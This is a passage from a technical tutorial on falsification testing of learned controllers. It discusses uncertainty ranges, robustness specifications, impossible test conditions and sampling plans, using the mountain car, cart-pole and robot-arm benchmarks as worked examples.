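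Bounds can be so wide that a run fails before the controller acts. In both papers, Shahrooei and colleagues required the cart to stay within 1 of the centre and the pole within 9° of vertical. They allowed shifts of up to 2 in the starting position and 0.2 radians (11.5°) in the starting angle. If the unshifted start is central and upright and all shifts are equally likely, 50% of starts break the position limit and 21% break the angle limit, so 61% break at least one. The 2022 range also included a motor force of zero, at which no command has any effect. A search over such a range can find many counterexamples without revealing a weakness in the controller.

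Wide bounds are still useful for exploration because they show how far the controller is from failing. It is best to keep a wide range for mapping where performance breaks down and a separate, justified range for the claim about the controller.

### Why data can contradict a range but not confirm it

Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, argue that measured data can rule out a range but cannot confirm that its width is right. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observation can refute a scientific theory but never prove it.

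An uncertainty model consists of equations with unknown parameters and a set of allowed disturbances. It is consistent with a data set if some choice of parameters and allowed disturbances reproduces every measurement exactly. If no choice does, the model is falsified. Otherwise it is only "unfalsified", since the next measurement may require a disturbance outside the set.

Hühnerbein and colleagues then calculate two sets. The optimistic one is the smallest set that can explain the data. The pessimistic one is the smallest set that contains every explanation the data allow. Suppose a team measures the power of three cars, with some error:

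| Car | Power consistent with the measurement |
|---|---|
| A | 0.00137 to 0.00147 |
| B | 0.00145 to 0.00155 |
| C | 0.00150 to 0.00160 |

The optimistic interval is 0.00147 to 0.00150, the shortest that contains a possible value for each car. The pessimistic interval is 0.00137 to 0.00160. A fourth car, D, gives 0.00125 to 0.00135, which lies outside both intervals. The optimistic interval therefore grows to 0.00135 to 0.00150, and the pessimistic one to 0.00125 to 0.00160.

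If a more precise measurement puts car D between 0.00131 and 0.00134, the optimistic interval grows again, to 0.00134–0.00150, but the pessimistic one shrinks to 0.00131–0.00160. Hühnerbein and colleagues prove that additional data never shrinks the optimistic set. The pessimistic set can grow or shrink, because new data may rule out previously possible explanations.

They tried both calculations on a simulated pendulum on a cart. The data came from the full nonlinear equations, while the model was linear, so the disturbances had to account for the approximation error. As they added data, the optimistic set grew, while the pessimistic set sometimes grew and sometimes shrank but stayed larger throughout. This agrees with their theory, but a test on one simulated machine gives little indication of how useful the two sets would be on real hardware.

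The optimistic set is the minimum range to test, provided that the equations and the assumed measurement errors are right, because any narrower range contradicts the data. The pessimistic set is a more cautious starting point, but it covers only explanations of the runs recorded so far. It may also be unbounded, since with too few sensors the measurements can be consistent with arbitrarily large disturbances that cancel out. With either set, the tester needs an extra margin for conditions that the data do not contain, and that margin has to come from engineering judgement or from a limit on use.

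### Box, ellipsoid or distribution

Once each quantity has an interval, the simplest set is the box that contains every combination of values. It suits bounds that come from separate sources, such as a motor tolerance and a goal position chosen by a customer. The box includes the corners, where every quantity is at an extreme.

An ellipsoid leaves the corners out. With nominal values w₀ and a matrix Σ that describes the spread and the correlation of the quantities, it is the set of all w for which

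(w − w₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₀) ≤ c

where c sets the size. An ellipsoid suits parameters that come from a fit, because fitting errors are usually correlated. If the recorded runs fix the ratio of motor strength to mass much better than either value, the ellipsoid is long and thin, and a box around it would include many combinations that the data exclude.

The difference between a box and the ellipsoid that fits inside it grows with the number of quantities. A circle that touches all four sides of a square fills 79% of it, but the corresponding ball fills only 16% of the box in five dimensions and 0.25% in ten. In the mountain car, where w has five numbers, replacing the box with such an ellipsoid would remove 84% of the conditions. This is a mistake if several quantities can be extreme at once. A cold morning, for example, may weaken the battery and thicken the grease in the gears.

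A distribution also specifies how likely each condition is, which the tester needs to estimate a failure rate. Testers who don't know the distribution often default to a uniform one over the box, but this is still an assumption. For example, it treats an almost empty battery as being as likely as a half-full one.

### Constant quantities and signals

Some quantities, such as the mass of a load, stay fixed for a whole episode, while others, such as wind or the position of a driver's foot, change during it. The annual ARCH competition for tools that analyse control systems includes both kinds. In its falsification category, participants look for initial conditions and time-varying inputs, within given constraints, that make a model violate its requirements (Ernst, 2020, *ARCH-COMP 2020*). The category still uses executable models and timed requirements (Khandait, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025*).

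To keep w short, testers usually describe a signal by a few control points and hold or interpolate the value between them. Yancosek and Baheri used two numbers each for the throttle and brake of a simulated automatic gearbox, eight for the height that a levitating magnet had to follow, and ten for the accelerator pedal in a model of an engine's fuel supply.

The number of points limits how fast the signal can change. If ten values each hold for two seconds of a 20-second run, no test can include a half-second press of the brake, and a controller that fails only on short pulses would pass every test. Holding the values also creates sudden jumps, which are realistic for a switch but not for a motor's temperature. For a quantity that cannot jump, the tester can interpolate between points and limit the difference between neighbouring ones. Repeating part of the test with twice as many points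 shows whether the result depends on the number of points.

Tests can miss a constant sensor error if it is modelled as a signal that may change at every step, even when the set of possible signals includes it. In the braking example of Ghosh and colleagues, the obstacle stood at 5, and each of the 100 sensor readings could lie anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5. These bounds allow a sensor that always reads 0.4 too far. But if a tester draws the 100 readings independently, their average falls within 0.06 of the true position in about 95% of runs, and a steady offset of 0.4 will practically never appear. A badly mounted sensor is better described by one offset that stays fixed during the run, plus a smaller error that changes at every step.

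### Linked quantities and scales

A box assumes that every combination of values is possible. Physical laws often exclude some of them. For a uniform rod of mass m and length L that turns about one end, the moment of inertia, which measures its resistance to turning, is

I = mL²/3

If the tester varies the rod's mass m and inertia I independently by ±50%, one combination has half the mass and 1.5 times the inertia. Such a rod could exist only if all its mass were at the far end. The tester can avoid such combinations by varying the causes, here the mass and its location, and computing the inertia from them.

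When an outcome depends only on the ratio of two quantities, a test can vary that ratio instead of each quantity separately. For example, whether the mountain car can drive straight up from rest on the valley floor depends on its power divided by the pull of the slope, which is nominally 0.0015/0.0025 = 0.6. The time to reach the goal, however, still depends on both quantities.

#### Linear and logarithmic scales

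A position offset of 2 cm matters about as much to the left as to the right, so equal steps on a linear scale make sense. Quantities that multiply, such as gain, friction and stiffness, usually fit a logarithmic scale better, where halving a value and doubling it are equally large changes. Cui and colleagues' control rates, for example, range from 5 to 100 Hz, with a nominal rate of 20 Hz. The extremes lie 15 Hz below and 80 Hz above the nominal rate, but they are nearly balanced as factors, since one is a quarter of the nominal rate and the other is five times it.

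The choice of sampling scale also affects the measured failure rate. If the tester samples the mountain car's power evenly on a linear scale over the published interval, 0.0005 to 0.0025, the controller that backs up once fails in 28% of runs. If the tester samples evenly on a logarithmic scale, the controller fails in 46%, because more samples fall at low power. Neither figure is more correct unless one scale matches how power varies in use.

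#### Dividing by a calibrated scale

Raw units also cause trouble when a method has to judge how similar two conditions are. Shahrooei and colleagues guide their search with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness value at untested conditions from nearby tested ones. For two conditions at a distance d, it assumes a correlation of the form

exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

where ℓ is a length scale. Suppose a tester used raw units and a single ℓ of 0.1 for the mountain car. The weakest and strongest engines differ by only 0.002, so their correlation would be 0.9998, and the model would treat them as nearly the same condition. Starting positions of −0.6 and −0.4 would have a correlation of 0.14.

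The solution is to divide each offset from nominal by a scale:

zᵢ = (wᵢ − nominal valueᵢ) / sᵢ

The scale sᵢ may be a tolerance, the standard deviation of repeated measurements, or the offset at which a reference controller loses a fixed share of its successes, and the choice determines what z means. With a tolerance, z = 1 is the limit of what the manufacturer promises. With a reference controller, z = 1 is a certain level of difficulty for that controller alone. If the scale is half the width of the interval, z is as arbitrary as the interval. A starting velocity of 0.003 gives z = 0.12 with the interval of Ghosh and colleagues, but z = 1 with the one in the 2022 paper by Shahrooei and colleagues.

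### Unknown dynamics as an input error

Some differences between a model and a machine don't correspond to any parameter in the equations. Gears have play, motors heat up, and the tester may not know which of several effects is responsible for a difference. The tester can bound their combined effect at the input instead of adding a parameter for each.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, did this for a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. If the controller asks for a torque u within the motor's limit, the pendulum receives

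u + Δ(u), with |Δ(u)| ≤ 0.25·|u|

The error Δ can be any function that obeys the bound, and it can change from one moment to the next. The bound therefore allows a constant actuator gain anywhere between 0.75 and 1.25, or a gain that jumps around within that range. A proof of stability can use the bound to cover all of these errors at once. To simulate one of them, the tester can set the error at each step to 0.25·s·u, where s is a constant or a signal between −1 and 1.

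The pendulum's equation shows what such a bound covers:

angular acceleration = (g/L)·sin θ − (μ/mL²)·angular velocity + (1/mL²)·torque

Here θ is the angle from upright, g is gravity, L the length, m the mass and μ the damping. A heavier pendulum responds less to the same torque, as if the gain were lower. The gain interval of 0.75 to 1.25 therefore corresponds to masses from 0.20 kg down to 0.12 kg, around a nominal 0.15 kg, apart from the change in the damping term. The bound does not cover changes in length, because it allows no error when u is zero, and length alters the gravity term, which acts even at zero torque. It does not cover delay either, because a late torque can still be acting when the current command is zero.

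A second experiment by Junnarkar and colleagues avoided this limitation by adding a disturbance of up to 0.075 N·m, a tenth of the motor's torque limit, regardless of the command. This fixed bound allows more error than the proportional one at commands below 0.3 N·m and less at commands above it. A tester who expects both friction and gain errors needs both bounds.

A drawback of this form is that it includes behaviour that no real machine shows, such as a gain that alternates between 0.75 and 1.25 every hundredth of a second. A controller may fail against such an error but cope with every constant gain in the interval. Repairing the controller after such a failure is also harder, because the counterexample does not identify the part responsible. If the tester knows that the uncertainty is mainly in the mass, varying the mass is more informative.

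### The published ranges for the mountain car

Three published tests of the mountain car chose different ranges, and a short calculation shows that the differences matter.

| Quantity | Ghosh and colleagues (2018) | Shahrooei and colleagues (2022) | Yancosek and Baheri (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Starting velocity | −0.025 to 0.025 | −0.003 to 0.003 | −0.025 to 0.025 |
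| Goal position | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Not varied |
| Speed limit | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.055 to 0.075 | 0.040 to 0.075 |
| Power | 0.0005 to 0.0025 | 0.0005 to 0.0025 | 0.0005 to 0.0025 |

The starting position varies only within its nominal interval, so varying it alone adds nothing new. The upper bound for the goal is 0.6 because the track ends there. None of the three papers gives a source for the width of the power interval, which runs from a third of the nominal value to 1.67 times it.

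#### Starting velocity

The two intervals for the starting velocity differ by a factor of about 8. Kinetic energy grows with the square of velocity, so the largest starting energies differ by a factor of about 70. At a velocity of 0.025, the car has about 19% of the energy it needs to climb from the valley floor to the nominal goal, compared with less than 0.3% at 0.003.

The wider interval changes the task. From the valley floor at nominal power, a car that starts to the right at 0.025 can drive straight up the hill. By the update rule, it gets over the steepest part with a speed of about 0.013 to spare. The minimum starting speed for this is about 0.022. The narrower interval covers little more than cars that have almost stopped, and from the valley floor at nominal power they always have to back up first. The wider interval therefore tests whether the controller can exploit a rolling start.

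#### Speed limit

The speed limits in the first two columns differ by exactly a factor of ten. An energy estimate shows whether a limit of 0.55 could ever affect a run. In the units of the update rule, the potential energy of the car at position x is

h(x) = (0.0025/3)·sin(3x)

On a run in one direction, the gain in v²/2 is at most the drop in h plus the engine's power times the distance. The fastest run that these ranges allow starts at rest near the right-hand end of the track, at x = 0.6, and pushes left at the maximum power of 0.0025 all the way to the wall at −1.2. The engine contributes 0.0025 × 1.8 = 0.0045. The drop in h is 0.00081 − 0.00037 = 0.00044. Together they give

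v = √(2 × 0.00494) ≈ 0.099

Stepping through the update rule gives the same figure. The fastest run to the right, from the wall to x = 0.6, reaches a speed of 0.090. The highest possible speed is therefore about 0.1, less than a fifth of the lowest printed speed limit. Every limit between 0.55 and 0.75 gives the same run, so only four of the five listed quantities have any effect.

If the experiments did use these values, the car could have reached a speed of 0.1, whereas the simulator normally limits it to 0.07. The specification that Ghosh and colleagues used included a bound on velocity, so the extra speed could have produced counterexamples that are impossible for the nominal car.

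A misprint is more likely. Ghosh and colleagues wrote that they placed the uncertainty around the values used in training, and the nominal 0.07 lies inside 0.055 to 0.075 but far outside 0.55 to 0.75. The two later papers print limits of the smaller size, but they are only partly independent evidence, because Baheri is an author of both and the 2022 paper closely follows the formulation of Ghosh and colleagues. We can't tell from the printed numbers which values the experiments used, so confirming the misprint would require checking the code that Ghosh and colleagues published.

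#### Testing that every quantity has an effect

A simple check would catch this kind of error before the main tests begin. For each quantity, the tester runs the controller at both ends of the interval, under several settings of the other quantities, and compares the trajectories step by step. Pass or fail results are not enough, because two different trajectories can both succeed.

If the trajectories are identical everywhere, either the value never reached the simulator or it has no effect anywhere in the interval. Testing an absurd value shows which. With a speed limit of 0.001, for example, the mountain car should barely move. If it still drives normally, the simulator isn't using the setting; otherwise, the setting works and the interval needs to cover different values.

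If the trajectories differ but the outcomes are similar, the controller is coping with the change. The quantity should stay in the range at least until the screen has tested it in combination with the others.

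## Defining failure and removing impossible conditions

Once the test range is fixed, the tester needs a rule for judging the runs. The rule must be strict enough that a useless controller fails, but possible to meet in every test condition, because a condition in which every controller fails gives no information about the one under test.

### Turning a rule into a number

The building block of a specification is the predicate, a function μ of the run that is positive when one simple requirement holds. For example, "the cart is within 1 m of the centre" becomes μ = 1 − |x|. Ghosh and colleagues combine predicates as follows:

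- "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, min(A, B).
- "A or B" is the larger, max(A, B).
- "Not A" is −A.

"If A then B" means "not A, or B". In one example, a quadcopter must fly below 3 m when its battery is below 30%. With battery level b and height h in metres, the rule's value is max(b − 0.3, 3 − h).

Two more operators cover time: "always" takes the smallest value over all time steps, and "eventually" takes the largest. The rule for the braking car in Ghosh and colleagues' work is an "always" rule, because its robustness value is the smallest gap between car and obstacle during the run. Testers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a notation that can attach a time limit to each operator. The falsification tool FalCAuN abbreviates the operators to "alw" and "ev", according to its grammar as reproduced on ecosyste.ms.

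The order of the operators matters. Suppose the quadcopter's flight has only two moments:

| Moment | Battery b | Height h | b − 0.3 | 3 − h | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.5 | −7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule "at all times, if the battery is low, the height is low" gives min(0.5, 1) = 0.5, so the flight passes. A tester might mistakenly write "the battery is always above 30%, or the height is always below 3 m" instead. This gives max(−0.1, −7) = −0.1, so the flight fails even though the craft never flew high on a low battery.

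Ghosh and colleagues treat a lower value as a more dangerous failure, but the ranking can depend on the units. Suppose a cart goes 0.3 m past its limit in one run, and a pole tilts 5° past its limit in another. The cart's margin is −0.3. The pole's margin is −5 in degrees, which makes its run look worse, but −0.087 in radians, which makes the cart's run look worse. Dividing each margin by its limit removes this dependence, but still assumes that exceeding either limit by 10% is equally bad.

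The tester also has to decide whether a value of exactly zero is a pass or a violation. Ghosh and colleagues count it as a violation, while Shahrooei and colleagues (2024) count it as a pass when they interpret the sign. Exact zeros can be common. For example, if the rule caps the mountain car's speed at 0.07 and the simulator clips the speed at the same value, every car that reaches the limit scores exactly zero on that predicate.

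### A robustness value for the mountain car

Under the rule of Ghosh and colleagues, a run of the mountain car is safe if the car reaches the goal quickly, or if it stays near its start and within a speed bound:

φ = max(μ₁, min(μ₂, μ₃))

where μ₁ concerns the time to the goal, μ₂ the distance from the start and μ₃ the speed. Shahrooei and colleagues (2022) use the same three requirements but apply the speed bound, ±0.04, to every run:

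φ = min(max(μ₁, μ₂), μ₃)

Neither paper prints the limits on time and distance. For illustration, let them be 100 steps and 0.3, and divide each margin by its limit:

μ₁ = 1 − (steps to reach the goal)/100

μ₂ = 1 − (greatest distance from the start)/0.3

μ₃ = 1 − (highest speed)/0.04

A run that never reaches the goal counts as 350 steps, the episode length in the 2022 paper, so its μ₁ is −2.5.

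An energy calculation shows that the controller that backs up once and then pushes right, starting from rest on the valley floor at nominal power, gets the car to the goal after about 78 steps. The car ends about 0.97 from its start, and its speed peaks at 0.056. The predicate values are therefore μ₁ = 0.22, μ₂ = −2.2 and μ₃ = −0.4. The 2018 rule gives max(0.22, −2.2) = 0.22, which is a pass, but the 2022 rule gives min(0.22, −0.4) = −0.4, which is a failure because the car drove too fast.

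| Run from the valley floor | μ₁ | μ₂ | μ₃ | 2018 rule | 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs up once, nominal power | 0.22 | −2.2 | −0.4 | 0.22 | −0.4 |
| Backs up once, power 0.0008 | −2.5 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Engine off | −2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car with its engine off gets the highest possible score under both rules.

### Rules that an idle machine can meet

With the limits chosen here, a car with its engine off also passes from any other start in the 2022 range, whatever the power or the goal position. It rolls back and forth around the lowest point, moving at most about 0.25 from its start and never going faster than about 0.011. A search would find no counterexample, and a proof that the controller meets the rule would be correct. The weak car in the second row fails only because its controller attempted the climb.

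The rule is reasonable if its purpose is to prevent harm, since a parked car harms nobody, but it is too weak to show that a controller can do the job. Under Ghosh and colleagues' rule for a simulated robot arm, a motionless arm also passes, because the arm only has to reach its target or avoid rotating unnecessarily. Rules with an "if" condition can be weak too. The quadcopter meets its rule on any flight that ends before the battery drops below 30%, so short flights would not test it.

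A weak rule can still produce useful counterexamples. Ghosh and colleagues found counterexamples for both of the mountain-car controllers they trained. In each one, the car failed to climb fast enough and also broke the distance or speed limit. Passing runs are harder to interpret because a car can pass either by climbing or by staying put. Recording which predicate determined the value would show how the car passed.

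A tester can detect a weak rule by applying it to controllers that are obviously useless, such as one that does nothing or one that picks actions at random. If they often pass, the rule needs another requirement. For the mountain car, a stricter version is

φ = min(μ₁, μ₃)

so that the car has to reach the goal in time and keep to the speed bound. The idle car then scores −2.5.

The training return cannot replace this rule because it does not depend on the car's speed. Any car that uses full power for 78 steps earns 100 − 7.8 = 92.2.

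#### Measuring a missed goal

The predicate μ₁ gives every car that misses the goal a score of −2.5, whether it stopped just short or never moved, so the score can't guide a search among failed runs. The tester could instead use the farthest position reached minus the goal position. The weak car, which gets to −0.04, would then score −0.49, and a car that stops at 0.40 would score −0.05. But this score barely distinguishes successes, because the episode ends at the goal and every success scores close to zero. Scoring failures by distance and successes by time would distinguish runs in both groups.

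#### Gaps between the text and the formula

A specification can also be weak because its formula doesn't match its purpose. In their motorway test, Shahrooei and colleagues (2024) require more than 0.5 m between the controlled car and the cars ahead and behind in the same lane. The printed formula is |x_ego − x_ob| − 0.5, where x_ego and x_ob are the two cars' positions along the road. If these positions are the centres of cars 5 m long, the cars already overlap by 4.5 m when the formula's value reaches zero. The formula also omits the same-lane condition, so as printed, overtaking a car in the next lane would break the rule.

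The code may handle both points correctly. A tester can check by placing two cars in positions where the correct result is known, such as bumper to bumper or side by side, and comparing the computed value with that result.

### Conditions that fail before the controller acts

The robustness value of an "always" rule is the minimum across the steps so far, so it can never rise as a run goes on. If the first state breaks the rule, no later action can undo the violation. The tester can therefore quickly detect starting conditions that make success impossible by computing the robustness value on the first state alone.

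The cart-pole range used by Shahrooei and colleagues appears to include starting states that already count as failures. It shifts the cart's position by up to ±2 and the pole's angle by up to ±11.5°, but the failure limits are ±1 and ±9°. If the shifts are spread evenly around a centred, upright start, 61% of starts fail at time zero under any controller, by the calculation in the previous section.

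The 2022 range for the motor force, 0 to 10, makes more conditions impossible. When a pole at rest leans at an angle θ, a push of size F on the cart can stop the fall only if

F > M·g·tan θ

where M is the mass of cart and pole together and g is gravity. With the standard simulator's total of 1.1 kg, a lean of 9° needs at least 1.7 N. Averaged over the permitted angles, about 8.5% of the force range is too weak, which raises the impossible share to about 64%. The true share would be higher still. A cart near the edge of its permitted stretch, for instance, has to leave it to catch a pole that leans outwards.

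#### Evidence about how the offsets work

These percentages depend on a reading that the published results contradict. Shahrooei and colleagues (2022) report that the lowest robustness value random search found in 25 cart-pole runs was −0.098, averaged over ten experiments. If positions started anywhere between −2 and 2, the most extreme of 25 random starts would be about 1.92 from the centre on average, which gives a value of −0.92 before the controller acts. The chance that all 25 starts lie within 1.1 of the centre is less than one in a million. Either the code applies the offsets differently from the printed description, or it scales the margins.

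The same question arises for the lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. A figure caption in the 2022 paper gives a horizontal limit of ±0.1, while the starting offsets reach ±0.5. If both use the same unit, 80% of the starts exceed the limit at time zero. But the standard simulator divides horizontal positions by ten when it reports them to the controller. If the offsets are in the simulator's internal unit, they reach only ±0.05 in the reported unit, and no start exceeds the limit.

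The results count against the 80% reading here too. Under that reading, the most extreme of 35 random starts would average about −0.39, but random search averaged −0.29. Neither paper explains how the offsets enter the simulator. The published code should settle this, as would a printout of the first state and its predicate values for a few extreme offsets. Any tester can add such a printout in minutes, and it catches unit errors that summary statistics would not reveal.

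### The least power that can reach the goal

Some conditions look harmless at the start but are still impossible. The mountain car needs momentum to climb, but a speed bound limits that momentum, so under this stricter rule no controller can succeed if the car's power is below some minimum.

At full power, the engine adds p to the velocity at every step, and the slope subtracts 0.0025·cos(3x). Let r = p/0.0025. The slope subtracts more than the engine adds wherever cos(3x) > r, which is between x = −arccos(r)/3 and x = +arccos(r)/3. The car has to cross this stretch to reach the goal, and it loses speed throughout the crossing even at full power.

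In the energy units of the update rule, the climb across the stretch costs

(0.0025/3)·[sin(arccos r) − sin(−arccos r)] = (0.005/3)·√(1 − r²)

The engine supplies its power times the length of the stretch, (2p/3)·arccos(r). The car's motion on entry has to supply the rest, and a speed bound c limits that to c²/2. The goal is therefore reachable only if

(0.005/3)·√(1 − r²) − (2p/3)·arccos(r) ≤ c²/2

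For c = 0.04, the right-hand side is 0.00080:

| Power p | Energy needed on entry | Reachable at c = 0.04? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.00092 | No |
| 0.00094 | 0.00080 | Borderline |
| 0.0015 (nominal) | 0.00041 | Yes |

The least power is about 0.00094. The published range runs from 0.0005 to 0.0025, so about 22% of it is impossible. This calculation treats the motion as continuous, but the simulator moves in steps, so a tester should confirm the boundary by simulation. The calculation also assumes that the goal lies beyond the whole stretch. At the least power, the stretch ends at 0.395, just short of the nearest goal at 0.4. With weaker engines, it ends slightly past 0.4, which hardly changes the result.

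How much of the power range is impossible depends strongly on the speed bound, c. For c = 0.03, the car needs a power of at least 0.00143, close to nominal, and 47% of the range is impossible. For c = 0.05, it needs at least 0.00042, which is below the whole range. A team that chose 0.04 as a round number could therefore remove the impossible conditions by allowing 0.05, if the car is safe at that speed.

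Under the rule as printed in 2022, none of these conditions is strictly impossible, because a car can pass by staying near its start. Cars with the weakest 22% of engines can pass only this way.

#### Dividing the failures

The calculation separates failures caused by the controller from those caused by the limits of the car. Suppose the car must reach the goal at 0.45 without exceeding a speed of 0.04, and the controller that backs up once starts from rest on the valley floor. It misses the goal below a power of about 0.00106 and breaks the speed limit above about 0.00111, so it fails over about 97% of the power range. No controller could have succeeded over about 22% of the range, but another could have over the other 75% of the range. At nominal power, for example, a speed of 0.029 on entry to the steep stretch is enough to reach the goal, so a gentler controller could pass.

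### Establishing that a condition is solvable

Few machines have equations simple enough for a calculation like this. The usual alternative is to look for any controller, however it works, that meets the specification in a given condition, because one success shows that the condition is solvable. For example, the mountain-car controller that always pushes in the direction of motion reaches the goal at a power of 0.0008, so that condition is solvable without a speed bound. The same condition is impossible with a bound of 0.04, so the tester has to repeat the check whenever the specification changes.

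An expert that knows w can often succeed where the tested controller fails. The expert may be a script written for the task, a network trained on that one condition, or a planner that tries many action sequences in the simulator and keeps the best. The condition may still be solvable if the expert fails, because a planner can run out of time or a script can follow a poor strategy.

Reachability analysis can show that a condition is impossible. For the mountain car, the tester divides positions and velocities into a fine grid and marks every state at the goal. The tester then marks each state from which some action leads to a marked state without breaking the speed bound, and repeats this until no new states are marked. If the starting state is still unmarked, no controller can succeed from it, apart from errors due to the grid. With steps of 0.001 in position and 0.0001 in velocity, the grid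 has a manageable 1.4 million states or so. A grid with 1,000 values for each of the cart-pole's four state variables would have a trillion, and one for a robot arm with several objects would be far too large to compute.

#### Finding where a run was lost

The same tools help locate the controller's mistake within a run. The tester restores the simulator to a state partway through a failed run and lets the expert take over. If the expert succeeds, the run was still recoverable at that point. Once a run becomes unrecoverable, it stays that way, because a recovery from a later state would also count as a recovery from the earlier one. The tester can therefore find the last recoverable state by binary search, which needs about nine takeovers for a run of 350 steps.

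The result is the last step from which the expert could still rescue the run. If that is step 200, something the controller did around then decided the outcome. If the expert fails even from the first state, the condition itself may be impossible. If the expert is imperfect, the step found may be earlier than the true one.

### LIBERO-RIG's solvability checks

Cui and colleagues checked the changed robot-arm tasks in several ways, and their experience shows how unreliable a failed check can be.

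For rotated commands, they replayed human demonstrations with each command rotated back by the same angle. At the two severity levels they checked, the replays succeeded at 93% to 107% of the rate for unchanged hardware. At the highest level of gain error, replays with the inverse gain succeeded at 94% to 100% of that rate. The figures above 100% are sampling noise, since each rate comes from 20 replays and one replay moves it by five percentage points. Even on unchanged hardware, only 70% to 90% of the replays succeeded, so a single failed replay is weak evidence that a condition is impossible.

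Cui and colleagues used a scripted controller to check whether the tasks were still possible under each of the 20 conditions. The controller follows the demonstrated path and reads the arm's true position at every step, and it confirmed that the tasks were possible under 14 of them. It replaced an earlier check that replayed the demonstrations at changed control rates. That check had wrongly suggested that even mild changes made the tasks impossible, because a replay cannot react when the arm lags behind or overshoots.

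For the shifted robot base, the same script confirmed 26 of 40 combinations of task group, severity level and direction. Of the 14 it rejected, 13 were solvable, because at least one tested model succeeded in each. Excluding all 14 would have discarded 13 valid tests.

Changing the camera can hide an object the model needs to see, even though the physics stays the same. Cui and colleagues replayed a demonstration under every changed camera and checked each frame. In 5% of the episodes with a changed camera, an object that mattered for the goal never came into view. Hidden objects did not explain the largest losses. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 0.23 with a moved camera, although no episode had a hidden object.

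The most doubtful case is the task of putting a mug into a microwave and closing the door. With the largest gripper pads, no model succeeded in more than 2 of 22 episodes. Cui and colleagues examined the contacts and found that the arm still grasps the mug but drops it on the way. They attribute the drops to an unstable grasp and consider the task feasible. Their explanation is plausible, but a demonstration with a firmer grasp would be stronger evidence.

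In every condition, either a model or a controller that knew the fault succeeded in at least one episode, so no change made a whole condition impossible. Some individual episodes may still be impossible, because each condition has 500 episodes with different tasks and starting states, and success in one does not show that the others are solvable.

#### What the expert knows

A controller that knows the fault has an advantage over the tested controller, which has to infer it from the arm's motion. A condition can be solvable for every controller that knows w but unsolvable for every controller with only the tested controller's sensors. The motor that someone may have wired backwards is an example, if the tested controller has no memory.

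To find out whether the sensors limit performance, the tester can give the expert only the observations that the tested controller receives. If the expert succeeds with w and fails without it, the remedy may be to add a sensor or memory rather than to train more. Cui and colleagues' replays used the true fault, so they show that the arm can do the task, but not that a model could learn to do it from images.

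### Whether impossible conditions should count

Impossible conditions are worth removing because they distort comparisons between controllers. If 61% of the cart-pole conditions fail at time zero, even a perfect controller has a failure rate of 61%. A search for the lowest robustness value will also tend to find the most extreme impossible starts, because they score lowest.

Someone who has to use the machine can object that a failure matters even if no controller could have prevented it. Suppose engine power is spread evenly over its range, and the weakest 22% of engines cannot climb the hill within the speed bound. Removing those conditions from the test could give an ideal controller a failure rate of zero, even though the cars with those engines would remain stuck in the valley.

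Both positions are right about different questions, so the tester should label the impossible conditions and report two failure rates, one over all conditions to describe the machine in use and one over the conditions known to be solvable to describe the controller. For the ideal controller in this example, the rates are 22% and 0%, so the team should look at the motor, the battery or the speed bound rather than at the training. Conditions that no check has settled need a third label, because treating them as impossible would improve the controller's score by leaving out the hardest tests. Cui and colleagues likewise publish their checks as extra information and do not use them to filter the scores.

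An impossible condition may also need a different rule. A car too weak to climb can still stay near its start and out of the way. The tester could write "if the power is at least 0.00094, reach the goal in time; otherwise stay near the start; and always keep to the speed bound". This brings back the option of staying near the start, which made the 2018 rule weak, but only for cars that cannot climb. The controller does not observe the power, so it would first have to detect that the engine is weak, perhaps from a short push. The rule would therefore have to allow some movement before the car settles.

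The tester can safely remove a starting state that cannot occur. For example, the simulator stops the mountain car at the left-hand wall, so a state there with a leftward velocity can arise only if the test sets it. Removing an unrecoverable state is less safe, because an earlier action may have led to it. If a robot begins each task where the last one ended, a controller that finishes one task in an unrecoverable position causes the next to fail. Removing that position from the starting states would hide the mistake from any test that does not run the tasks in sequence.

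## Sampling the range and reading the result

Once the tester has a test range and a rule for judging runs, they have to choose which conditions to run. Every sampling plan can miss failures, and the choice of plan affects what the tester can conclude if every run succeeds.

### What each plan can miss

The costs below are for five uncertain quantities, as in the mountain car.

| Plan | Runs | Failures it can miss |
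|---|---|---|
| One quantity at a time, at both ends | 11, with the nominal run | Those that need two changes at once or a middle value |
| Every corner | 32 | Those away from the extremes |
| Grid with ten values per quantity | 100,000 | Those between the grid values |
| Combinatorial coverage of pairs, three values per quantity | 11 | Those that need three particular values at once or a value not on the list |
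| Uniform random | Any number | Those in small regions |
| Latin hypercube | Any number, fixed in advance | Those in small regions |
| Low-discrepancy sequence | Any number | Those in small regions |

Changing one quantity at a time takes few runs and makes the cause of a failure easy to find. Testing every corner, where each quantity is at its minimum or maximum, takes twice as many runs with each added quantity, so ten quantities need 1,024 runs and twenty need more than a million. A grid with ten values per quantity takes ten times as many runs with each added quantity, and many of those runs are wasted. The 100,000 runs of a five-dimensional grid contain only ten different engine powers, so if power alone decides the outcome, ten runs would give the same information.

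Combinatorial coverage, a method from software testing, tests a few values of each quantity and skips most of the combinations. Five quantities with a low, a nominal and a high value have 243 combinations. A well-chosen set of 11 runs covers every pair of values for every two quantities, and a set of 33 covers every triple. The method suits quantities with few possible values, such as the type of road surface. For continuous quantities, the result depends on which values the tester chose.

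Uniform random sampling draws each run independently, which leaves clusters and gaps but makes the statistics simple. A Latin hypercube removes the gaps in the range of each quantity taken separately. For 200 runs, the tester cuts each quantity's interval into 200 equal slices, takes one value from each slice and combines the values of different quantities at random.

The mountain-car controller that backs up once fails over 28% of the published power interval. If only the power varies, a Latin hypercube of 200 runs gives 56 failures, plus or minus one, while 200 independent random runs would typically give between 44 and 68. The hypercube's advantage shrinks when failure depends on combinations of variables, because it only spreads out the values of each variable separately.

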